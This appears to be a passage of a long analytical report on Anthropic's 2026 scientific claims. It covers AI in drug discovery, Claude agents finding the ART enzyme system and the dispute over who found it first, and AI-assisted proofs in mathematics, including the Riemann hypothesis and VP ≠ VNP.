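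Roland's account of the drug industry's spending supports him. Most of the AI research deals that drug companies signed in 2025 were for discovery, mainly of small molecules. Investors understandably favour discovery because a laboratory can test a new molecule in weeks, while a better method of choosing patients may take years to validate.

Noam Solomon, who runs the Israeli-founded company Immunai, predicts in Calcalist's *Anthropic wants to disrupt drug discovery* that AI will flood the industry with drug candidates and make it harder to decide which deserve a trial. But cheaper molecules would also help scientists test more possible targets in cells and animals. They would still have to choose which few to test in people.

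Researchers already use AI on hard problems as well as easy ones. Mint reports that they use it to pick targets and to identify patients well suited to a treatment, and Pairaudeau sees a big impact on the choice of targets. Rentosertib is an example. But so far these uses have produced promising drug candidates rather than a proven improvement in phase 2, so Devereson is right that this is where important evidence is missing.

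### What nobody has measured

Alistair Henry, head of research and development at the drug company UCB, gives a more specific version of Pascal Soriot's objection that disease and biology are complicated. He told pharmaphorum that scientists probably understand less than 20% of human biology. The number is a guess based on how many published assumptions later turned out to be wrong, but an AI model that learns from the papers containing those assumptions will learn the mistakes too.

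Kazimi recalls a related argument between Andy Grove of the chipmaker Intel and the chemist Derek Lowe. Grove thought drug discovery should learn from the rapid progress of computer chips. Lowe replied that people designed chips from the ground up and know the rules that govern them, whereas living things evolved over billions of years.

Drug developers don't need to understand everything about a drug. People took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They knew that it worked because they had tried it, and an AI model can't get that kind of knowledge through more reasoning.

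The shortage of data also makes the models harder to train. In mathematics and programming, a developer can give a model millions of problems and check its answers automatically, but in biology even an answer that experts agree on may be wrong. Kauderer-Abrams said that biology often has "no single unambiguous source of truth" to train on, and that Anthropic has had to find new ways to turn biological data into training problems.

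Solomon thinks the most serious gap is in data about patients. Information about proteins and molecules is relatively stable, he says, so a company can collect it once and reuse it. Predicting who will benefit from a drug requires blood tests, biopsies and medical records collected from the same people over years, and most of those belong to hospitals and drug companies. He says Anthropic and OpenAI don't have such data and won't get it unless drug companies share or sell it.

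He is selling a solution to the problem he describes. Immunai has collected 50,000 samples and hopes to have a million within four or five years. Anthropic's partnerships with drugmakers could also give Claude access to some of their data for particular projects, even if Anthropic can't train its models on it. Still, his basic point is sound, because a model can't learn which patients respond to a drug if nobody has recorded the results.

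Scientists are trying to fill the gaps in several ways. Xaira switches off single genes in cells, or exposes the cells to chemicals, and measures what changes. A model trained on enough of these experiments can start to predict the effect of changing two or three genes at once, or of changing one in a type of cell that wasn't in its training data. The experiments can show cause and effect, which records of sick and healthy people often can't. A paper Xaira published in April 2026 covered 16 cellular contexts, and the company is now moving on to tissues that matter more for treatment.

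Revalia Bio takes donated human organs that are unsuitable for transplant, keeps them alive for a few days, and samples them far more often than doctors could sample a living patient. This could be very useful for predicting liver damage, but a few days is too short to watch a slow disease develop. Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, uses physics to simulate how molecules interact, because there are far too many possible molecules to test them all. Its simulations can help design a drug but can't show whether the drug's target causes the disease.

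### Which doubts better models could remove

Better models could probably remove much of the doubt about molecules. Laboratories can test a compound against hundreds of proteins fairly cheaply, so developers can collect the data they need to predict many unintended effects. Predicting harm to a whole organ, such as the liver problems in the rentosertib trial, is harder and will require more experiments on human tissue.

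Models could do more with existing data to find drug targets. Some people are born with a faulty copy of the gene PCSK9, and they have low cholesterol and less heart disease. Researchers inferred from this that blocking the protein the gene encodes was likely to help, and drugs that do so are now on the market. AI could search genetic databases for more cases like this. But many diseases have no such gene, and a variant that protects someone from birth doesn't prove that a drug will help once the person is ill. For those diseases, researchers will need new experiments in cells and tissue, followed by a trial.

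A better model would help least with the patient problem, because someone has to collect samples before and after treatment, follow the patients and record who got better. If Immunai keeps to its plan, it will have its million samples in about 2030 or 2031. Any drug that developers choose using those samples will still have to go through trials.

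## Did Claude discover a new gene-editing system?

When Anthropic announced the discovery in September 2026, nobody had shown that it was a new gene-editing system. Claude agents had noticed an unusual arrangement of genes in viruses that infect bacteria, and early experiments suggested that part of it is active. Anthropic did not know what the arrangement does. A biologist in Copenhagen then said that his group had found it first and had been discussing it with Claude.

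### Reverse transcriptases and CRISPR

Cells normally copy genetic information from DNA into RNA. An enzyme called a reverse transcriptase does the opposite, using RNA as a template to build matching DNA. HIV depends on one, and drugs that block it were among the first treatments for the infection. Bacteria use some reverse transcriptases to sense invading viruses, and some viruses use them against other viruses. Biologists use these enzymes to copy RNA into DNA in the laboratory and in some kinds of genome engineering.

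In bacteria, the gene for a reverse transcriptase often sits beside a partner protein's gene and a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA but does not use to make protein. The three parts may work together, so biologists look at the DNA around an enzyme's gene for clues to what the enzyme does.

CRISPR is a defence that bacteria use against viruses. A bacterium that survives an infection can store a fragment of the virus's DNA in its own genome, between copies of a short repeated sequence. If the virus returns, the bacterium copies the fragment into RNA. The RNA guides a protein to the matching viral DNA, and the protein cuts it. Scientists turned this into a gene editor by supplying their own RNA. CRISPR is called programmable because they can aim the same protein at a different gene by changing only the RNA.

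In a genome, CRISPR looks like a row of evenly spaced repeats. A similar row next to an enzyme's gene is therefore worth investigating, though genomes contain a lot of repeated DNA that is unrelated to gene editing.

### How the agents searched

Anthropic formed its biology research group in spring 2026. Its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) notes that several great tools of biology began when a scientist noticed something odd in nature. One was the enzyme Taq polymerase, which came from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring and became the basis of the DNA-copying method PCR. Anthropic wanted to know whether AI could notice such things systematically.

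*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, argues that this might help because ordinary search software sorts genes by features chosen in advance, so it misses oddities nobody thought to look for. A human expert can spot them but cannot read billions of sequences, and the databases double in size every four years.

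The scientists asked Claude to search for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases and gave it five known examples to start from, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which republished a New York Times report. The database it searched held 1.9 billion protein clusters. Much of the DNA in such databases comes from microbes and viruses collected in the sea, soil and other habitats, and scientists know the function of only a fraction of the genes.

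About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, writing their own software to find similar genes and study the promising ones. They found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed those to 20. NDTV Profit's *Claude Uncovers CRISPR Like Previously Unknown Enzyme System Hidden in Bacteriophages* reports that the agents processed about 210 million tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes, which made the search fairly cheap by 2026 standards. Anthropic says the same analysis would take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

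One agent was reading the raw DNA of a jumbo phage, a bacteria-infecting virus with an unusually large genome, when it noticed a repeating pattern next to a reverse transcriptase gene. According to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026), the agent recognised the resemblance to CRISPR, counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for an earlier description. It then filed a report for the scientists to review.

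Yoon and colleagues used records of the agents' sessions to trace how this happened. They also found signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that Claude spotted the repeats by reading the sequence itself, but much weaker evidence about whether anything it had learned in training made it more likely to look there or take the pattern seriously.

Anthropic named the family array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. Each system has a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and an array of units about 200 nucleotides (DNA letters) long. Each unit is roughly three times as long as a typical CRISPR repeat and the stored fragment beside it combined, so the array resembles CRISPR in its general layout but not in its details.

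The enzyme was already known. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper in the Journal of Virology that described a reverse transcriptase, and a non-coding region next to it, in a giant phage called MarsHill. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats and connect them with the partner gene.

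### What Anthropic saw and what it suspected

Some of the evidence came from a 2022 experiment in which other researchers recorded all the viral RNA in a microbe infected with jumbo phages. According to Anthropic, Claude retrieved their raw data by itself and found high levels of RNA from the ART arrays.

In initial laboratory experiments, Anthropic's scientists then found that the array produces a series of distinct short RNAs, as it might if each unit had its own function. Yoon and colleagues took this as a sign that different RNAs might direct the enzyme, much as they direct CRISPR's cutting protein.

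| Statement about ART | Status when Anthropic announced it |
|---|---|
| The enzyme gene, partner gene and repeats sit together in jumbo phages | Seen in DNA sequences |
| Infected cells contain a lot of RNA from the repeats | Seen in the 2022 data |
| The RNA comes in distinct short pieces | Seen in Anthropic's first experiments |
| The reverse transcriptase is active and uses these RNAs | Suspected |
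| Changing the RNA would change what the system does | Suspected |
| The system can edit genes | Suspected |

The suspicion that ART is programmable rests largely on its resemblance to other programmable systems. Manney (2026), in *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed*, quotes Anthropic's argument that only "a handful of other systems" share its characteristics, all of which are programmable and do things like cut, copy or paste DNA. This is a sensible reason to study ART before the thousands of other candidates, but a handful is a small sample, so an exception would not be surprising.

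The evidence is stronger for TIGR-Tas, a family of systems found by the laboratory of Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing at MIT and the Broad Institute. Like ART, TIGR-Tas occurs mostly in viruses that infect bacteria and has regularly spaced repeats. The McGovern Institute at MIT says those repeats encode an RNA guide that interacts with the system's protein. Nobody had yet established that ART's RNAs and enzyme interact at all. If they do, a good test of programmability would be to alter one of the RNAs and see whether the enzyme acts on a different target.

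### How biologists and investors reacted

Zhang read the preprint and called the repeats "genuinely intriguing". He said they merited further investigation and called the work an exciting example of how AI agents can contribute to biology. Anthropic itself released his statement, so it is not a random sample of expert opinion. The statement is also carefully limited, and in the published version he makes no claim about gene editing.

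Aaron Engelhart, the Minnesota geneticist who said the results do not demonstrate gene editing, added that they do not explain the mechanism either. He too thought the finding deserved more work.

Bonnie Berger, who leads a computational biology group at MIT, told TecnoAndroid, or another outlet that its article *Claude scopre un enzima simile a CRISPR* drew on, that scientists find interesting patterns in sequences fairly often and that the slow part is working out what the patterns do. She also thought many scientists could spend a whole career without coming across this one. She worried that people who lazily hand their research to AI will produce a flood of minor observations that crowds out focused work on promising cures.

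If Berger is right, Claude sped up a step that wasn't holding biology back much. CRISPR's history supports her view. Researchers took a long time to understand its repeats, then needed most of another two decades to turn it into an approved medicine. Agents might shorten the first stage considerably, but someone would still have to do the experiments.

The biologists therefore agreed on the main point, that ART is an interesting pattern with no known function. Amodei gave a different impression in his announcement on X, where he called it the "Claude-led discovery of a molecular machine" that Anthropic suspected could be a new gene-editing mechanism. He hedged the claim about gene editing but not the word "machine", which suggests that ART has a known function.

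He was more careful at the UN Security Council the same day. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that he called the finding "preliminary", though he also said it might have uses in gene therapy. He predicted profound progress "in the near future" on ancient diseases. Nobody knows yet whether ART will be useful in medicine, so it cannot support that prediction.

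Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement, Scripps News reports. Panariello (2026), in *Cosa succede se Claude mette il camice ed entra in laboratorio*, links the fall to Amodei's post and says it affected some companies. Neither source gives the size of the drop, so it may have been small. At most, the fall shows that some investors thought a competitor to existing gene editors had become more likely. They may also have sold because they thought AI could find many more such systems, which would be a better reason to sell than ART itself.

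The announcement and the preprint were more cautious than the headlines. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it did not know ART's function, and the preprint's abstract ends by claiming only that AI can "initiate" biological discoveries. The charge of overselling is fair against Amodei's post but much weaker against the paper. Some of the exaggeration came from journalists. Goel's headline in Business Standard calls ART a "gene-editing system", though the article says its function is unknown.

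### How much did Claude do by itself?

Anthropic said Claude had found ART with only high-level direction from its scientists. Gustavo Sudre, who works on AI and brain imaging at King's College London, thought this was a real change. An assistant usually gets a dataset and instructions for analysing it, whereas these agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting.

Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave more of the credit to the human researchers. Peter Yoon, the preprint's lead author, used to work in the lab of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Finkelstein counted four of the six authors as senior molecular biologists. He thinks AI is very good at searching for a needle in a haystack when experts organise the search, because it can follow a huge number of dead ends without getting bored.

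Both descriptions fit what happened. The scientists chose the kind of enzyme, supplied the five examples, set up the system the agents worked in and tested the result. The agents decided which of 200,000 enzymes deserved attention. How much the five examples guided the agents depends on how closely those examples resemble the jumbo-phage enzyme. The New York Times noted that Anthropic had not described its precise prompts. Publishing them would help outsiders judge how much guidance the agents had.

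Human help can also come through training, where it is less visible. Anthropic says that a single team does everything from training Claude in biology to running the laboratory. Experts who teach a model what makes a gene system interesting may influence what it finds, even if they later give it only a short prompt.

### Mestre's claim

Within days of the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that ART was not new to him. He and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years and called them "jumbotrons".

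Mestre says he first came across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022. He then worked briefly as a consultant for ReNegade Therapeutics, which filed a patent application in 2023 covering a number of reverse transcriptases, including his. The filing names him as a co-inventor. He later moved to Copenhagen to study the enzymes in more detail, but his group had not published its findings when Anthropic announced ART.

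The 2023 patent filing is strong evidence that he knew about the enzymes years before Anthropic's search. But the dispute over priority is about the repeats and the partner protein, because Anthropic doesn't say Claude discovered the enzymes. Mestre says his group had recognised the repeats and the partner protein more than a year before the announcement, or by about September 2025. If so, the filing probably does not describe them.

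Two other pieces of evidence support him. The New York Times reviewed Slack messages, figures and other material documenting his research and his conversations with Claude. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, said his group had been talking with Mestre about these systems for years and that many people in the field knew of them. Shipman's remark doesn't show whether they knew about the repeats, but it makes it very unlikely that Mestre invented his interest in ART after the fact.

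So Anthropic may well have published the full arrangement first without being the first to notice it. This happens often in science, and scientists usually give most of the formal credit to whoever publishes first. This case is unusual because Mestre had shared his unpublished work with Claude.

He had used Claude for about three years to write code, draft manuscripts and do administrative tasks, and had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on jumbotrons. His group had also analysed the 2022 RNA data that Claude later retrieved, and had shared that unpublished analysis with Claude. "The resemblance was striking to us," he said.

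### Could Claude have learned it from Mestre?

Anthropic denied it. In a statement on 27 September, it said that it knew of no earlier published work describing the ART system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. If that is true, Mestre's conversations could not have influenced the search. Outsiders cannot check these claims without access to Anthropic's training data and internal records, but they are specific and would be very damaging to the company if they proved false.

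The first part of the answer does not contradict Mestre, who agrees that his group had not published but claims that they had made the discovery.

Mestre at first stressed the possibility that Anthropic had trained later models on his work, and he doubted that agents could have found the systems so quickly. He said that jumbotrons are rare and that their RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequence. By early October, he told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that he could not show that Anthropic had deliberately taken anything. He now thought it more plausible that the search had involved much more existing scientific knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

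Coincidence is also plausible. The enzyme was already in the public record, and an agent that reads the DNA around thousands of reverse transcriptases has a fair chance of noticing a long row of repeats. Once it had found them in a jumbo phage, existing data on RNA from jumbo-phage infections were an obvious place to look next. This makes the overlap that struck Mestre most weaker evidence of copying. Finkelstein said that research groups often converge on the same result, and Amodei mentioned a Stanford team that had independently described a similar but distinct system.

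On the public evidence, independent rediscovery seems more likely than a leak, though not by enough to dismiss Mestre's concern. Researchers could test this by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before he shared the work. If that model found ART, his conversations could not have been necessary, but a failure would be hard to interpret because an older model might be worse at biology. An independent search of the training data for Mestre's drafts would be more direct. OpenAI has faced a similar complaint over a result in mathematics, so a trusted way to run such checks would be useful beyond this dispute.

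In October, NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reported no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's unpublished work. Anthropic updated its announcement page on 28 October, and the summary still described ART's function as unknown.

Anthropic has already lost a devoted user over the dispute. Mestre had said that Claude completely changed how he did science, and he had started using Claude Science only a month before the announcement. Afterwards he began winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other companies' models. Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate to give unpublished results to tools like these. That would be a problem for Anthropic, because its science plans depend on researchers bringing it their hardest unsolved questions.

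## What has Anthropic achieved in mathematics, and what is disputed?

Between July and November 2026, mathematicians working with Anthropic's models disproved the Jacobian conjecture and proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. A Claude model also proved VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of computation. Computer programs have checked all three results, so there is little doubt that they are true. People still disagree about who deserves the credit and what a proof is worth if nobody understands it.

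Alto Adige gives no reasons for the researchers' doubts about mathematics, which could concern results Anthropic already had or ones it hoped for. The strongest results came very late, so the researchers probably gave their views before the 20 November announcements.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Before or after Nature's report |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Before |
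| 10 August | Better bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function | Before |
| 7 September | Blowup in the Euler equations, with an outside force | Before |
| September | Computer-checked version of Fermat's Last Theorem | Before |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | At about the same time |
| 20 November | Blowup in the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations, without an outside force | At about the same time |
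| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | After |

Andrew Wiles had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. Claude spent 11 days, largely by itself, translating a proof into a form that a computer could check, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Judging by the first four results alone, a researcher could fairly have said that Anthropic had yet to solve any of the greatest problems, but that was no longer true as of 20 November.

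### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Mathematicians want to know when they can reverse such a map, which requires each output to come from exactly one input. They can't reverse x², because 3 and −3 both give 9.

Calculus provides a test that works close to any given point. The Jacobian matrix lists how fast each output changes as each input changes. If its determinant is not zero at a point, the map is reversible near that point. The conjecture concerns maps that pass this test everywhere:

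Let F be a polynomial map from n complex variables to n complex variables. If the determinant of its Jacobian matrix is a nonzero constant, then F has a polynomial inverse.

With one variable this is easy to prove, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line. With three variables it is false. On 20 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on X that he had found using Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his post. The map turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

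F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Checking it requires two calculations. One is to work out the nine rates of change, put them in a 3×3 table and calculate the determinant. When x, y and z are all zero, the rows of the table are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), so the determinant is −2. For other values the entries are much more complicated, but every term containing x, y or z cancels in the determinant, which is still −2.

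The other calculation is to put in three different points:

- (0, 0, −1/4)
- (1, −3/2, 13/2)
- (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

At the middle point, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. Then F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The other two points also give (−1/4, 0, 0). Three inputs give the same output, so the map has no inverse. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension.

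Finding the map was much harder. The UCLA mathematician Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The three formulas have degree at most seven, so their determinant could have terms up to degree 18, with 1,329 coefficients besides the constant. All of these have to be zero, but three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust. There is no obvious reason any choice of 360 numbers should satisfy 1,329 equations, and a computer trying combinations at random would almost certainly never find one that does.

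The map works because multiplying a linear factor by a quadratic can be reversed locally but not globally, which is what a counterexample needs. Three different pairs give the cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), since any of its three linear factors can be paired with the product of the other two. Near any one pair, however, the product determines the factors. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move slightly, so anyone who knew which root belonged to the linear factor can still identify it.

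These pairs have too many dimensions, so the construction uses only a three-dimensional slice of them. One type of slice is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, though most are not. Tao can prove that this type works but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

According to *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, the model did not give such an explanation with its map. People supplied most of the explanation within about a day. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with a separate proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with the work that led to the map.

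### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the distribution of primes to the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. He conjectured that every input at which the function equals zero has a real part of 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If he was right, the number of primes below any given number stays very close to the best estimates.

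In the summer of 2026, a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased Claude model to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. It failed but improved a related result. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that mathematicians had previously proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie where the hypothesis places them, and that Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. The model worked alone for about a day and a half, according to Yeniçağ's *Matematiğin 150 yıllık dev kilitlerinden birine yapay zekâ eli değdi*. It divided the work among 60 agents and tried 650 ideas. Anthropic's mathematicians then checked the argument, as did the proof checker Lean.

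Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* warned that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. That was reasonable, because a bound of 67.2% still allows infinitely many exceptions. Alpöge announced a full proof 102 days later.

He did so on 20 November in a four-page note on his personal website, with a link to 17 million lines of Lean code in place of a normal paper. The proof also covers the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Many theorems in number theory depend on this generalized version.

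Lean rejects any step that does not follow from earlier ones, but it can't check whether the statement at the top of the file is the one mathematicians care about, so somebody might have proved an easier statement by mistake. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and two independently written checkers also accepted the proof.

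Anthropic had a part in the proof through its employee and its model, but its part was oddly informal. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Alpöge had written to Amodei the previous Sunday to ask about making the proof public, and that the company declined to comment on the day of the announcement. Alpöge called the timing "horrible". The announcement came one day after Anthropic's shares began trading, too late to help sell them at the offer price.

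Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released his own unfinished proof of about 900 pages within hours. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. People have since found possible flaws in it, some with AI's help, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Under its rules, at least two years must pass after a solution is published, so the listing is not evidence against Alpöge's proof.

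Few people expected the proof so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of Clay's seven Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2026. Experts who doubted AI's progress in mathematics were therefore badly wrong at least once, which is a reason to be less confident in similar doubts about other sciences.

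### Blowup in fluids

Another Millennium Prize problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. It asks whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so blowup would mean that the equations sometimes stop describing the fluid.

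The official problem lets a smooth outside force push the fluid. According to Scientific American, most experts leave the force out because they have assumed that it makes no difference. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realised that the force might be enough to cause blowup, and proved this for rougher forces in similar equations.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up this approach in about 2025. In August 2026 they proved blowup with a smooth force in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. As Tao (2026) describes the method, they repeatedly add small, fast ripples to a flow. The existing flow amplifies each set of ripples exponentially until the ripples dominate, just in time for the next, finer set. They published on 7 September. The next day OpenAI announced that its own agents had proved blowup for the full Navier–Stokes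 equations, also with a smooth force.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an external force, which is a stronger result than OpenAI's blow-up with a force. With heavy use of AI, they computed an approximate flow that keeps repeating its shape at smaller and smaller scales. They then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. This was one of the routes experts had expected to work.

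They and Matei Coiculescu released a similar proof for the Euler equations on the same day. OpenAI had written that its agents resolved an unforced version of the Euler question during the September project, so the three may not have been the first.

### VP ≠ VNP

The determinant of a table of numbers is a sum of products, some added and some subtracted. The permanent is the same sum with every product added. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) gives the example of the 3×3 table containing the numbers 1 to 9 in order, which has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450. A 13×13 table has more than six billion products, so calculating them all is impractical for large tables. Mathematicians have long had shortcuts for the determinant but have never found a good one for the permanent.

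In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists if a calculation may use only additions and multiplications. Anthropic released a proof on 23 November. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the proof shows that the number of steps for an n×n table must grow at least as fast as

exp(c · (log n)^(4/3)), where c is some positive constant.

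A method counts as efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n¹⁰. A power nᵏ equals exp(k · log n). For any fixed k, (log n)^(4/3) eventually becomes much bigger than k · log n, so no efficient method can exist. The bound is still far below the roughly 2ⁿ steps of the best known method, and the minimum number of steps needed could be anywhere in between.

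OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Its exponent is 5/4, compared with 4/3 in Anthropic's proof, so Anthropic's bound is slightly stronger. Lance Fortnow, who studies computational complexity, called VP ≠ VNP the field's most important result of the year "for now".

Anthropic's 70-page paper lists an internal research model as its author, and the company said at release that no human mathematician had checked the proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written programs have since accepted the proof. The proof does not settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP, which concerns all the operations a computer can perform. But Aaronson now feels for the first time that a proof that P ≠ NP may not be far away.

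### Who deserves the credit?

Anthropic can claim some of these results more easily than others. VP ≠ VNP and the August bound on zeta zeros came from its own models, and the company announced them itself. Its claim to the September work on fluids is the weakest. Buckmaster has said it was a personal collaboration, with no official involvement from either man's employer, and that they used OpenAI's models as well as Claude. He credits the basic idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

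Buckmaster is also in dispute with OpenAI over its Navier–Stokes proof. He says OpenAI began work only after hearing of his progress. OpenAI agrees that a rumour, which it later connected with Alpöge and Buckmaster, prompted its effort on 1 September. But Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company denies all the allegations about the proof's origins. OpenAI has acknowledged that the pair solved the forced Euler problem first. Even on OpenAI's account, the rumour may have helped the company by suggesting that the problem could now be solved.

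Someone from Anthropic sides with the people complaining in this dispute, though Anthropic had to answer a very similar complaint in the gene-editing dispute. Masullo kept his ideas away from AI because of this kind of concern. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford, explained that a model might produce a proof without giving proper credit. If many mathematicians come to share this concern, AI companies will find it harder to get the expert help that several of these results needed.

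The amount of help the models needed varied widely. For the zeta bound, Claude began with one broad request. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach. He had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified problem, and he guided Claude to a setting where they might also work together on the real one. According to his account, quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude then supplied tens of steps that left him in awe, including the right length for a crucial chain of transformations.

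Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The comparison seems fair for the Riemann hypothesis. The main evidence about who did what is Alpöge's account, and he might be expected to favour Claude because he works for Anthropic. But he also describes in detail how he steered Claude, and a mathematician has little to gain from giving away the credit for such a proof.

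The proof of VP ≠ VNP is better evidence that a model can do mathematics without a person guiding it. Anthropic says the model discovered the result, and OpenAI's proof on the same day suggests that more than one company's AI had become able to solve the problem.

### Does anybody understand the proofs?

Mathematicians usually convince each other that a theorem is true by explaining why it is true. The program Lean can certify a theorem even if no person has followed the proof, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked the results of 20 November by how well people had digested them. The Euler proof was readable, while the Navier–Stokes paper was "technically human-readable" but needed more work. The Riemann proof existed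 only as code, and he expected it to take some time to digest.

Alpöge did not fully understand the proof either. He wrote in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Conrad called releasing a proof in that state "frankly completely outrageous".

Conrad's objection is strong if the purpose of a proof is to teach people something. The hypothesis has no immediate practical use, and mathematicians already believed it, so the new ideas in the proof matter more than the confirmation that it is true. But by releasing the code, Alpöge let other people start looking for those ideas sooner than if he had waited until he understood everything. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that within about two weeks they had cut the code from 17 million lines to 300,000, and to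 76,000 in one version. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted an explanation of the methods.

STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, has already changed its rules because of this problem. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), by the conference's programme committee, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but each may submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, roughly twice as many as in recent years. A video can't prove that someone understands a long proof, but it is much harder to fake than a signature on the paper.

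Tao worries instead that young mathematicians may lose years of work in the rush and that companies use AI on open problems mainly to test their models, as he told Elisabeth Bumiller of The New York Times in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*. He was reacting chiefly to OpenAI, which had released hundreds of mathematical papers at once in October. The same complaint could apply to Anthropic, and it may be closer to what Nature's sceptics had in mind than doubts about whether the results are correct.

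The economist Filipe Campante is more hopeful. In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, he argues that people can't use knowledge they don't understand, so experts who can explain AI's proofs will become more valuable. He cites an experiment in which readers of a German newspaper trusted it less but visited it more after trying to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. The experiment didn't involve mathematics, and models may also become good at explaining proofs.

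### From mathematics to medicine

Investors who read that Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis might conclude that Anthropic will soon cure cancer. The idea has some merit. Amodei included the ability to prove unsolved theorems in his definition of powerful AI, and Claude went from failing at the problem to helping prove it in just over three months. A model that can do this can probably do a lot of the reasoning in biology too.

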